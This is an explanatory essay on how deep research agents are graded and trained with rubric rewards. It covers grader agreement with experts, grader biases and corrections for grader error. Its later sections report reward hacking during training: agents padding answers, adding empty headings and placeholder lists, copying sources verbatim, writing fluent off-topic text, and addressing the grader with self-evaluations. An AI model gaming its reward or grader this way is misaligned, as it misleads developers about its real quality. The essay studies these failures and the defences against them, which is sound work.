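These agreement rates mean little unless we also know how often two experts agree with each other. Suppose each comparison of two reports has a right answer, and each of two experts finds it 80% of the time, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68% of the time. Even a perfect grader would agree with either expert only 80% of the time. So a grader that agrees with experts 71% of the time is doing well if the experts agree with each other only 68% of the time, but would be poor if they nearly always agreed.

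Agreement generally falls as the grading task gets vaguer. It was high for DeepWeb-Bench's table cells, which have reference answers, and only slightly better than chance for RubricAtlas's general rules about flawed arguments.

### Marking one criterion

Sharma and colleagues tested graders on the human-written criteria in ResearchRubrics. Nine experts marked 303 reports, one from each of three agents on each of the 101 tasks, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the same reports. With two possible marks, met or not met, the macro F1 between graders and experts ranged from 0.72 to 0.76, so the choice of grader made little difference.

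They then varied the marks and the wording of the criteria. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed best with the experts overall:

| Reports from | Two marks, no examples | Two marks, with examples | Two marks, lengthened by a model | Three marks, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Gemini | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| OpenAI | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

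Adding a third mark, "partly met", lowered this grader's macro F1 by 16 to 19 points. Some of the drop is expected, because random marking would score about 0.5 with two equally common marks and about 0.33 with three. Merging "partly met" into "not met" can also remove disagreements but never create one. Still, the third mark doesn't seem worth adding. The three agents finished in the same order with and without it, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating the agents any better.

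Changing the wording of the criteria had similar effects on the grading of all three agents' reports. Adding short examples raised the grader's agreement with human marks by one to three points when it chose between two marks, and by up to four when it chose among three. Having a language model lengthen the criteria lowered agreement by about 20 points. At 0.51, the grader did hardly better than tossing a coin for each criterion, though the longer wording may often have changed the requirement and the grader may have marked the new one correctly. A developer who wants clearer criteria should add a few examples by hand and check the new wording against human marks.

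An F1 score also doesn't show the direction of a grader's errors. A grader that is too generous and one that is too harsh could both score 0.74, yet they would give the same agent very different scores.

### Judging a whole report

RACE grades each report in DeepResearch Bench by comparing it with a reference report. Du and colleagues tested this method on 50 Chinese tasks. Four agents wrote a report for each task, and three experts scored all four reports. There were more than 70 experts in total, all with master's degrees, and each worked on at most three tasks. The main measure was how often the grader and an expert ranked the same report higher in a pair.

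| Method | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| One expert compared with another | 68.4% |
| RACE | 71.3% |
| RACE without weights | 71.1% |
| RACE with the same criteria for every task | 68.3% |
| RACE without a reference report | 66.6% |
| Plain request for a score | 58.9% |

Simply asking the model for a score did only nine points better than chance. The reference report and the criteria written for each task both helped, but the elaborate weighting added almost nothing.

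RACE agreed with the experts slightly more often than they agreed with each other, but a lead of three points on 50 tasks is too small to show that the model judges better than an expert. If the simple calculation with independent experts holds, an expert finds the right answer 80% of the time and RACE about 86%, so RACE picks the worse report about one time in seven. "Right" here means only what experts would tend to prefer. Du and colleagues left 13 of the 50 tasks out of two of their other measures because the experts' scores on them were so inconsistent.

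The correlation between average scores hardly separates a good grader from a bad one. Across the four agents, RACE's averages had a correlation of 0.995 with the experts' averages, but the plain request for a score reached 0.989. With only four agents, two of them clearly ahead, almost any sensible method will get the averages roughly right. Random errors also cancel over many tasks, so a grader can be useful for comparing agents even if its grade for a single report shouldn't be trusted.

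### Length, position and family

A grader's errors don't average out if they consistently favour one kind of report. Longer reports tend to score higher on ResearchRubrics, which may be because the grader favours length or because longer reports contain more. Results from *DRACO*, Perplexity's test, suggest that length alone doesn't guarantee a high score. Perplexity's best version scored 18 points higher than OpenAI's agent, though it produced about 9,000 tokens (pieces of words) per task and OpenAI's produced about 25,000. But these counts may include reasoning that never appeared in the reports, and comparing products can't isolate the effect of length. A direct test would be to pad a report with repetition and check whether its score rises.

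Long or complicated citations can also lower a report's score, so Du and colleagues strip the citation formatting from reports before grading them with RACE.

When a grader compares two texts, their order can affect the result. Swapping the order of the agent's report and the reference lowered RACE's agreement with experts from 71.3% to 69.6%. The usual remedy is to grade both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of gradings.

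A grader might also prefer reports from models made by the same company. This is a concern for DeepResearch Bench because Gemini wrote the reference reports and did the grading, and Gemini's agent came first. DeepResearch Bench also tried graders from other companies, and Gemini matched the experts slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (70.8%) or OpenAI's o3 (68.1%). That is mild evidence against a strong bias in the grader toward its own company's models, but every grader used the same Gemini references, which could still have favored Gemini's agent.

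DRACO's results are more worrying. Perplexity had three models grade the same reports:

| Agent | Gemini 3 Pro as grader | GPT-5.2 as grader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, using Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | 50.4% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8% | 42.7% | 70.1% |
| Gemini | 59.0% | 37.8% | 61.4% |
| OpenAI (o3) | 52.1% | 31.7% | 49.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7% | 31.9% | 58.7% |

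The top of the DRACO paper's ranking is stable across graders, but the paper describes the whole ranking that way, and the order of OpenAI's agent and Claude Opus 4.5 depends on the grader. OpenAI's agent won by 5 points when Gemini graded and lost by 9 when Claude graded, and the two were almost tied when GPT-5.2 graded.

The results give mixed evidence that graders favor models from their own family. When Claude replaced Gemini as the grader, the two plain Claude models gained 10 and 12 points, while Gemini's agent gained 2 and OpenAI's lost 3. But Perplexity's agent, which also runs on Claude, gained only 5. GPT-5.2 didn't favor OpenAI's agent over Gemini's, scoring both 20 or 21 points lower than the Gemini grader did. The graders' settings also differed, as only Gemini had any reasoning switched on.

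Human marks on the same reports would show which grader was closest to human judgment. Perplexity chose Gemini 3 Pro after an internal comparison with human grading, but the paper doesn't give the results. Until someone publishes such marks, a narrow gap between agents from different companies is more trustworthy if graders from at least two companies agree on it.

### What grader error does to a comparison

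Suppose an agent's answers are either good or bad, and *p* is the share that are good. Let Se be the share of good answers that the grader passes and Sp the share of bad answers that it fails. The grader also passes some of the bad answers, so the pass rate it reports is:

observed pass rate = *p* × Se + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp)

If a model grader accepts 90% of good answers (Se = 0.9) and rejects 80% of bad ones (Sp = 0.8), an agent whose answers are good 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%. An agent whose answers are good 50% of the time scores 55%. The true gap between the agents is 10 percentage points, but the gap between their scores is only 7.

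If the grader has the same error rates on both agents, the observed gap between them is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here. A grader that does better than chance therefore shrinks the gap but keeps the agents in the right order. Detecting the smaller gap takes more tasks, about twice as many for a gap of 7 points as for one of 10.

A developer can undo the shrinkage by having people label a sample of answers and using it to estimate Se and Sp. Rearranging the formula gives:

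*p* = (observed pass rate + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

For the first agent, this is (0.62 − 0.2) ÷ 0.7, or 60%, its true pass rate. If people label 100 good answers and 100 bad ones, the uncertainty in Se and Sp alone gives the estimate of an agent's true pass rate a margin of about 7 points either way. The estimated gap between the two agents has a margin of only 1.4 points from this source, because an error in Se or Sp moves both estimates in the same direction.

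All of this assumes that the grader is equally accurate on every agent. Suppose a third agent writes fluent, confident answers, and the grader catches only 60% of its bad ones:

| Agent | Truly good | Good answers passed (Se) | Bad answers failed (Sp) | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 62% |
| Second | 50% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 55% |
| Third | 55% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 67.5% |

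The third agent is five points worse than the first but appears more than five points better. More tasks would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Correcting all the scores with the same Se and Sp would still leave the third agent in first place.

The developer can correct for this by having people check a random sample of each agent's answers. If people pass 55% of the third agent's sample and the grader passes 67.5%, the developer subtracts 12.5 points from that agent's overall score. For the first agent, the developer subtracts 2 points. This restores the right order on average, but it takes many labels. With 200 labelled answers per agent, the corrected gap of 5 points would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. A sample of that size is enough to cast doubt on the third agent's lead in the grader's scores, but confirming that the first agent is better would take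 several times as many labels.

### When experts have to use their judgement

Human labels only help if people can agree on them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge research ideas by asking which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Nobody can look up the right answer, and carrying out both projects to see which turns out better would take months.

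They built the test like this:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, each describing a research problem.
2. Ten safety researchers took part, four for each prompt. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. The test kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart.

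Before the discussion, two researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time, about the same as chance. Afterwards, agreement was 49% across all confidence levels and had improved only for strongly confident preferences, to 68%. The final 92 pairs have an estimated agreement of 77%, partly because the score gap removes close calls.

Even on these clearer cases, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers only 60% of the time. Chance could explain the scores of all the other models, the lowest of which was about 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

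Part of the problem was that the models' judgements depended on the order of the proposals. Swapping the order changed a model's stated probability that one was better by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged the probabilities from both orders, which removes the preference for a position but doesn't otherwise improve the model's judgement. The models whose probabilities shifted most still tended to do worse.

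The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to focus on that. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts but only 60% of all pairs, so it got only about 4 of the 18 same-prompt pairs right. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. A grader of research reports could easily have the same weakness and reward a report for echoing the user's request.

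A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More effort does seem to help Fable 5, which scored 48% on its lowest effort setting and 60% on its highest. But more time might also help the researchers agree with each other, so it wouldn't necessarily close the gap between them and Fable 5.

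Most criteria in a deep research rubric are easier to grade than the judgements in TASTE. A model can check whether a report gives a list price, for example, but a criterion such as "recommends the most promising direction for further research" calls for the same kind of judgement as TASTE. Before using a model to grade such a criterion, a developer should have several experts mark a sample independently. If the experts agree no more often than they would by chance, their marks can't be used to check the grader, and the criterion probably shouldn't count towards the score.

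### Testing the grader

A developer can find out what a grader misses by planting errors in a report that people have already checked. The developer changes one thing and has the report graded again. In a report on Hemgenix, for example, the developer could change the fall in bleeding in year five from 90% to 60%, or delete the sentence about supplies returning. The mark for the criterion that covers the edit should change, and the other marks should stay the same. A few hundred such edits give an estimate of Sp for each type of fault, without anyone having to label new reports.

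Harmless edits test for the opposite mistake. Rewording a paragraph or changing the citation style shouldn't alter any mark for content. If it does, the grader is responding to something other than the criterion.

Planted errors are usually easier to catch than natural ones, because whoever plants them tends to choose obvious mistakes. The errors in DREAM's tests, such as the myth of a flat Earth, are especially obvious. A grader that misses planted errors is unreliable, but it may still miss subtler errors even if it catches every planted one, so the developer also needs people to grade some unaltered reports.

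Grading the same reports several times measures consistency. DRACO's overall scores had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 points over five gradings, but an average over thousands of marks can be steady even when many of the marks aren't. If a grader tossed a coin for 550 of DRACO's 3,934 criteria and always gave the same mark on the rest, the share of criteria passed would still vary by only about 0.3 points. Developers should also count how often individual marks change. Taking the majority of several gradings makes unstable marks steadier, but it doesn't correct mistakes the grader makes every time.

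When a company retires or updates the model behind a grader, the developer has to check the grader again and regrade the old reports before comparing them with new ones. The same Perplexity reports scored 70.5% with one grader and 50.4% with another.

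## What happens when the grade becomes the training reward?

When a report's grade is also the reward, training compares several reports on the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If an agent writes four reports on haemophilia treatments and they score 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, training moves the agent towards the first report and away from the last.

The calculation doesn't account for why the first report scored higher. The agent learns to repeat whatever earned the extra 0.2, whether that was explaining how long each treatment lasts or adding a "Durability" heading with nothing useful underneath.

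Rare mistakes of this kind have little effect on a test's results. If one report in a hundred has an empty heading that earns an undeserved 0.2, the average score rises by only 0.002. But if an agent in training writes a group of 16 reports for each question, about 15% of groups will contain at least one empty heading. Each undeserved reward makes empty headings a little more common, so they appear in more groups and earn more reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the reward rises while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls.

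### Criteria from a model's memory

The basic method for rewarding open-ended answers comes from *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Anisha Gunjal and colleagues, whose training questions came from medicine and science. A language model writes criteria for each question, each with a title, a description and a weight. A model then grades the answers against these criteria, and the weighted score is the reward. Gunjal and colleagues didn't try this on deep research, according to *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*.

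*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) calls criteria "closed-book" if the model that writes them can't search. Such criteria can be out of date from the start, and they tend to be vague. Only 22% of the closed-book criteria examined in the paper named specific content that a report should contain, compared with 56% of criteria written after a search.

### How DR Tulu rewrites its rubrics

DR Tulu, the predecessor of DR Tulu 2, is an open agent with eight billion parameters. Its rubrics change during training:

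1. Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 uses the results to write an initial set of criteria. These stay in place throughout.
2. The agent researches the question and writes several reports.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, the pages the agent found and the current criteria, then writes new criteria. Positive ones reward strengths or useful facts that the rubric doesn't cover yet. Negative ones penalise bad habits that appear in the reports.
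4. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion. The reward is the weighted score plus small amounts for correct formatting, searching and good citations.
5. The training procedure updates the agent.
6. The program deletes any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same. It keeps a limited number of the others, choosing those on which scores varied most.

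The last step saves money because, as with whole questions, a criterion on which every report scores the same can't affect training.

Step 3 lets the rubric include facts that the initial search missed. If one report includes the fact that Hemgenix supplies returned in April, GPT-4.1 can add a criterion for it. A plausible false claim could get into the rubric the same way, although a model that checked a set of these evolving criteria found no factual errors.

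The agent first learned to imitate about 16,000 examples of research steps and answers written by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then used about 9,000 questions that call for long answers. About 5,000 came from people's conversations with search-based assistants and a scientific research tool, and 4,000 from the Rubrics as Rewards data. The final run took 25 days on 16 GPUs.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After | OpenAI's deep research |
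|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (scientific literature) | 72.3 | 86.8 | 79.6 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 38.1 | 50.2 | 53.8 |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 74.3 | 79.2 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 39.0 | 43.4 | 46.9 |
| Average | 54.5 | 63.7 | 64.9 |

DR Tulu's average is close to OpenAI's, which is impressive for such a small model. The comparison is approximate because two of OpenAI's scores come from samples of 100 questions. DR Tulu costs about a fifth of a cent per ScholarQA-CS2 question, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's. Its largest gain was on ScholarQA-CS2, which grades citations as well as content. DR Tulu's reward included citation quality, and the share of cited statements supported by their sources rose from 65.3% to 88.6%.

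The evolving rubrics explain only a small part of the improvement. In shorter runs, Shao and colleagues changed the source of the criteria and measured the gain over the agent's starting point:

| Criteria used for the reward | Training steps | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general rubric | 500 | +7.2 | −1.5 | −4.6 | −5.3 | −1.1 |
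| Closed-book | 500 | +9.8 | −2.7 | −4.6 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| Written after a search | 500 | +9.4 | +0.4 | −2.7 | −0.1 | +1.7 |
| Written after a search | 650 | +7.1 | +5.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +3.1 |
| Written after a search, then evolving | 650 | +8.8 | +4.6 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +4.0 |

The 650-step runs began from a different version of the agent, so they aren't comparable with the 500-step runs. Of the two 650-step runs, the one with evolving rubrics scored about one point higher. Shao and colleagues expect the advantage to grow with more training but stopped the comparison at 650 steps because of the cost. They trained the final agent for 1,900 steps.

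The small average gain in the closed-book row can mislead, because it combines a large improvement on one test with losses on the other three.

### Doing the research before writing the criteria

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* uses a research agent to write grading criteria. The agent first searches for facts that a good answer should contain and for common mistakes. A model then turns this evidence into separate criteria with equal weight. The training set has only 1,000 tasks: 300 from ResearchQA, 600 medical and science questions, and 100 long writing tasks.

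The main comparison was between two versions of the same eight-billion-parameter model, trained with different criteria. The version trained with the criteria that came with the training questions scored 73.2 on ResearchQA and 42.6 on DeepResearch Bench. The version trained with criteria that GPT-5 wrote after doing research scored 73.7 and 43.0. Both scored three to four points higher than the starting model, so nearly all of the gain came from training with either set of criteria. The half-point difference between them could easily be chance. No version was trained with criteria that GPT-5 wrote without doing research first, so it is unknown whether the research helped.

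*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) writes the criteria and the question together. Its pipeline takes a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and breaks it into an evidence tree of about 55 increasingly narrow questions, each with supporting documents. DeepSeek-V3.2 works from the narrowest questions upwards to write one broad research question and about seven criteria. GPT-5.1 then checks each question together with its criteria. It dropped 8% of these pairs and kept 9,064, nearly all of them revised.

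An agent trained on these pairs averaged 68.3 on three of DR Tulu's four tests (all except HealthBench), against 68.2 for DR Tulu. It used 750 GPU-hours, roughly a thirteenth of DR Tulu's total. That gap is partly due to the setup, since DR Tulu waited for live searches while the new agent searched saved documents, and the two projects used different GPUs. The number of reports written during training is a fairer measure. The new agent wrote about 72,000, roughly a seventh of DR Tulu's 486,000.

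Zhu and colleagues also kept the questions fixed and replaced only the criteria. After 75 training steps, the agent averaged 67.1 with criteria from the tree, 64.8 with closed-book criteria and 63.3 with criteria written after a search. The tree had an advantage because the questions came from it too. A model that writes criteria without seeing the tree has to guess which parts of a broad topic the question was meant to cover. The gain might be smaller for real users' questions, which don't come from a tree.

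The two projects also got opposite results on searching. Search-based criteria beat closed-book criteria by 1.5 points in DR Tulu's comparison and lost by 1.5 points in this one. Differences this small may be due to the setup or to luck.

A test of the rubrics themselves gives more convincing evidence for the tree. Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors. Rubrics from the tree scored the original above the altered copy 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.8% for rubrics written after a search. A reward that misses fewer factual errors should be harder to exploit, at least through false claims.

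### Learning the criteria from human preferences

People find it easier to say which of two reports they prefer than to write a rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* uses 5,651 pairs of reports, each compared by at least three of 16 experts. One model writes a rubric for the question that both reports answer, and a grader scores the reports with it. The first model gets a reward of +1 if the report that most experts preferred scores higher and −1 if it doesn't. Another model's rating of the rubric adds to the reward, and a badly formatted rubric loses a point.

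On pairs kept out of training, rubrics from the best rubric writer matched the experts' choice 65.7% of the time. The figure was 60.8% for rubrics from GPT-5 and 48.8% for a fixed general rubric, which is no better than chance.

Two experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a practical upper limit. But each label is a majority vote, so the actual limit depends on why the experts disagreed. It would be about 71% if they differed only in taste and about 92% if they made independent mistakes, so the rubric writer may be close to the limit or far below it.

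The gain was larger in agent training. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent scored 41.8 on DeepResearch Bench before this training, 43.4 after training with GPT-5's rubrics, and 49.3 after training with the learned ones. A Qwen model supplied the reward and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the test, so the agent wasn't simply learning to satisfy the model that graded the test.

### When the reward rises and the reports get worse

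Shao and colleagues describe two ways reports exploited DR Tulu's reward. Some copied search results word for word, which almost guarantees that the cited page supports the text. Others earned rubric points with an overlong paragraph, then added many irrelevant cited statements to earn the citation reward too.

A much more serious failure occurred when *Deep Research as Rubric* let an agent write its own criteria. After each round of training, the improved agent wrote new rubrics for the next round. Early rubrics could contain serious errors. One for a question about stroke prevention rewarded answers that recommended taking two kinds of blood thinner at the same time, which conflicts with standard practice. Later rounds corrected that error, and an eight-billion-parameter agent did well after three rounds. The researchers then deliberately continued for five rounds with a 30-billion-parameter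 model:

| Round | Average reward in training | Share of scores at 0 or at least 0.99 | Average on three research tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 10% | 50.8 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 5% | 51.3 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 20% | 51.1 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 25% | 22.7 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 77% | Training collapsed |

By round 4, the agent was writing fluent text about the wrong subject and earning its highest reward yet. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought the training was going well.

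Two studies from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, examine the problem in models that answer medical and science questions. These models don't browse the web, but the rewards work the same way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then graded the answers using the same criteria.

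With the weaker grader, the reward kept rising while the panel's marks levelled off. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit. In medicine, the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weaker grader. It stayed between 15% and 21% with the better one.

The graders' mistakes were of three kinds, each about a third of the total:

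- **Partial answers.** The criterion asked for two things and the answer had only one.
- **Missing statements.** The grader inferred something that the answer never said.
- **Loose matches.** The answer covered the right topic but not the specific point.

The weaker grader made about seven times as many mistakes, but the mix of mistake types was almost the same. This suggests that some of the mistakes come from how people and models write criteria. For example, splitting "compares cost and durability" into two criteria would remove one opportunity for partial credit.

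A better grader can't fix what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

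Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the criteria reward. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 9% went to criteria about whether claims were true or the answer avoided something undesirable. Longer answers met more criteria and also contained more false claims. These changes happened together, but the study doesn't prove that the imbalance caused them.

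In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found an even steeper decline. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 also score the model's answers to ResearchQA questions every 20 steps. The scores that Claude gave peaked near step 200, then fell by about 21 points by step 600, while those from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. By the end, every answer ran to the maximum length, with repeated headings and placeholder lists that satisfied criteria about structure but contained little information.

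Models can also address the grader directly in their answers. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work by Yun He and colleagues in which models fooled the grader by adding long evaluations of their own answers.

### Ways to make the reward harder to exploit

The most direct defence is to penalise each trick once it appears. DR Tulu's negative criteria do this automatically. In a small experiment with one question asking for a survey of a technical subject, some answers contained irrelevant Python code, a tendency of the underlying model that no fixed criterion covered. GPT-4.1 added a penalty for the code, which then became less common. But this works only if the model that writes the criteria identifies the trick as a fault.

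Yang and colleagues instead make it harder for the model to rely on any one criterion. At each training step, their method ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria, the same ones for every answer to a question so that the scores remain comparable. An empty "Durability" heading earns nothing on the steps that leave out its criterion. On ResearchQA, the method raised the average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4. On a difficult set of medical questions, the gain was two points.

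Overlapping criteria weaken this defence. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and leaving out each group as a whole raises that to 50%, and this improved the results further.

Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most had the opposite effect, lowering the late score on the medical questions from 28.2 to 27.0. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria that the model is learning to exploit. DR Tulu also favours criteria on which scores vary, so it may carry the same risk, although it keeps its initial criteria and regularly adds new ones.

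Even the best dropout run on ResearchQA lost 16 points after its peak. The ordinary run reached 67.5 around step 200, ten points higher than the late average with dropout. Stopping it then would have helped more than dropout did, but the developer needs a signal other than the reward to know when to stop.

One such signal is the score from a second, better grader, which is affordable if it marks only a sample of answers at intervals. Mahmoud and colleagues propose another that needs no outside grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and a program measures how likely the model would be to write the same answers without it. As the model learns what the rubric requires, seeing the rubric makes less difference to that likelihood. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weaker grader's reward never indicated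 a stopping point.

*Deep Research as Rubric* uses a rule to stop when the share of extreme scores, shown in the table of five rounds, exceeds both 15% and twice the previous round's share. This would have stopped the 30-billion-parameter model at round 3, before the collapse. The paper says the rule also worked at round 3 for a 14-billion-parameter model, but the published figures imply a share of only about 6% in that round, too low to trigger it. The rule needs more testing before anyone relies on it.

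*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately give a grader specific biases. Because they know the biases, they can identify when exploitation begins and test methods for detecting it.

### Checking the result with something other than the reward

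When the same kind of grader supplies both the training reward and the final score, a higher score can mean that the reports are better or only that they suit the grader. Using a different model for the final test helps only with mistakes that the two graders don't share. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, even judges from three companies favoured the trained model when they used the rubric, but not when they judged without it.

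The four deep research projects all measured their main gains with model graders, and most of those tests use rubrics. DR Tulu's genetics test, which has 47 questions based on facts that experts compiled, used GPT-4.1 as the grader, the same model that wrote the training criteria. Each project also has some evidence from outside this loop:

| Project | Who wrote the training criteria | Outside check | Result |
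|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1 | Short questions with answer keys | Rose from 58.0 to 62.4 |
| Deep Research as Rubric, with GPT-5's criteria | GPT-5 | Three multiple-choice exams | Changes of +3.2, +1.0 and −1.5 points |
| DeepRubric | DeepSeek-V3.2, revised by GPT-5.1 | Reports with planted errors | Original scored higher 93.9% of the time |
| Learned rubric writer | A model trained on experts' choices | Experts' choices between new pairs of reports | 65.7% agreement |

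DR Tulu's result is the most useful for judging the trained agent. The agent was trained only on long answers during reinforcement learning, yet it became better at finding short facts, which padding can't explain. On ScholarQA-CS2, its reports were also less than a third as long as those from OpenAI's deep research. The multiple-choice exams test the agent too, but not its reports. The last two checks test the rubrics, so they can't show whether an agent later learned to game the rubrics.

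None of the four projects' main results include people's comparisons of reports from before and after training. The preference study already had the experts and the procedure for this. Its guidelines allow 10 to 15 minutes per pair, so getting three opinions on each of 200 pairs would take about 125 hours. If people preferred the trained agent's report in 60% of the pairs, the margin of error would be about seven points, small enough to show a real improvement.

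## Do high scores mean useful research?

Someone choosing between two agents may find that one scores 92% on BrowseComp and the other 70% on DRACO. Those scores help only if each test's tasks resemble the ones they will give the agent and the grading criteria match what they need.

### Tasks people bring and tasks a grader can mark

A parent might ask an AI agent, "My son has severe haemophilia A. Should we wait for gene therapy?" A useful agent would ask how old the son is, because the FDA approved the gene therapy Roctavian only for adults, and would explain that Roctavian is no longer sold in the US. The advice also depends on how well his current drug works and how much uncertainty the family will accept, so no test maker can write the answer in advance.

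A test maker might make the request gradable by changing it to "Compare the approved gene therapies for haemophilia by bleeding rate, durability and list price as of 31 March 2026." A grader can check nearly every line of the resulting report. But the new question omits the son, whose age may have been the most important fact in the original request.

Perplexity's filter for *DRACO* makes the same trade-off. It kept only requests where several experts would agree on what a good answer looks like. That rule is sensible for a test, but it excludes questions like the parent's, where good doctors might disagree.

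In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) at the phone maker OPPO had seven experts expand the 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, because the team considered the originals too brief. The new versions specify things like the report's length, scope and format. The experts also wrote a checklist of three to five items for each task, 419 in total. An agent given the expanded version has a much clearer idea of what the grader wants, but a real user's request is often as brief as the originals.

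### Do different tests favour the same agents?

The best evidence would come from running the same agents, with the same search tools, on both a short-answer test and a report test. In separately published results, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.73% on BrowseComp, a short-answer test, and OpenAI's deep research scored 51.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 also led on DRACO, a report test, but by less than 8 points. This comparison is weak evidence because the tools differed between the tests and OpenAI's agent may have changed.

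DR Tulu provides better evidence of a link, since reinforcement learning on long answers also made it better at finding short ones. But it is only one agent, and ranking different agents by each skill could still produce different orders.

Even tests of long reports disagree with one another. Zhang and colleagues graded 12 agents with RACE (the comparison with a reference report), with FACT (the citation check) and with their own checklists. These are the results for five of them, with MiroFlow's English and Chinese runs averaged:

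| Agent | RACE | Citation accuracy | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 51.0 | 57.1% | 63.0% |
| OpenAI (o3) | 46.3 | 66.0% | 57.5% |
| MiroFlow | 41.7 | 19.7% | 63.5% |
| Perplexity | 41.6 | 5.3% | 51.6% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30.1 | 18.2% | 67.5% |

Tongyi DeepResearch came last of the 12 by RACE and first on the checklists. The rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.24 across all 12 agents. Without Tongyi it rises to 0.62, so a single agent accounts for much of the disagreement. Still, someone choosing the top-ranked agent would pick a different one depending on the column.

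Perplexity's citation accuracy of 5% looks wrong. It was 90.2% in the original DeepResearch Bench. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their harder prompts lowered such scores, but they also report an average of 29 supported citations per Perplexity report. At 5% accuracy, the reports would have to average more than 500 citations each. A fault in collecting or matching the links seems more likely than such a large drop in quality.

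### What goes wrong in the reports

The OPPO team also classified the failures in about 1,000 reports. Five language models from different companies described what had gone wrong, and their descriptions were merged into 51 concepts. Three experts then helped to reduce these to 14 types of failure in three groups. The percentages are shares of all the failures, not of the reports:

| Group | Type of failure | Share |
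|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (28.1%) | Shallow analysis | 11.1% |
| | Misunderstood requirements | 10.6% |
| | Rigid planning | 5.6% |
| | Analysis too narrow | 0.9% |
| Retrieval (33.1%) | Too little outside information | 16.3% |
| | Failure to cross-check | 8.7% |
| | Failure to combine sources | 2.9% |
| | Misrepresented information | 2.9% |
| | Poor handling of information | 2.3% |
| Generation (38.8%) | Fabricated content | 19.0% |
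| | Departure from the specification | 10.7% |
| | Lack of rigour | 4.3% |
| | Repetitive padding | 2.5% |
| | Poor structure | 2.3% |

The largest type, fabrication, covers professional-sounding terms, methods or references with no factual support. It tended to occur alongside too little searching, perhaps because agents that haven't found the evidence write the report anyway.

Zhang and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that agents struggle with evidence and verification rather than with understanding the task. Misunderstood requirements account for more failures than missing cross-checks do, and for more than three times as many as failure to combine sources.

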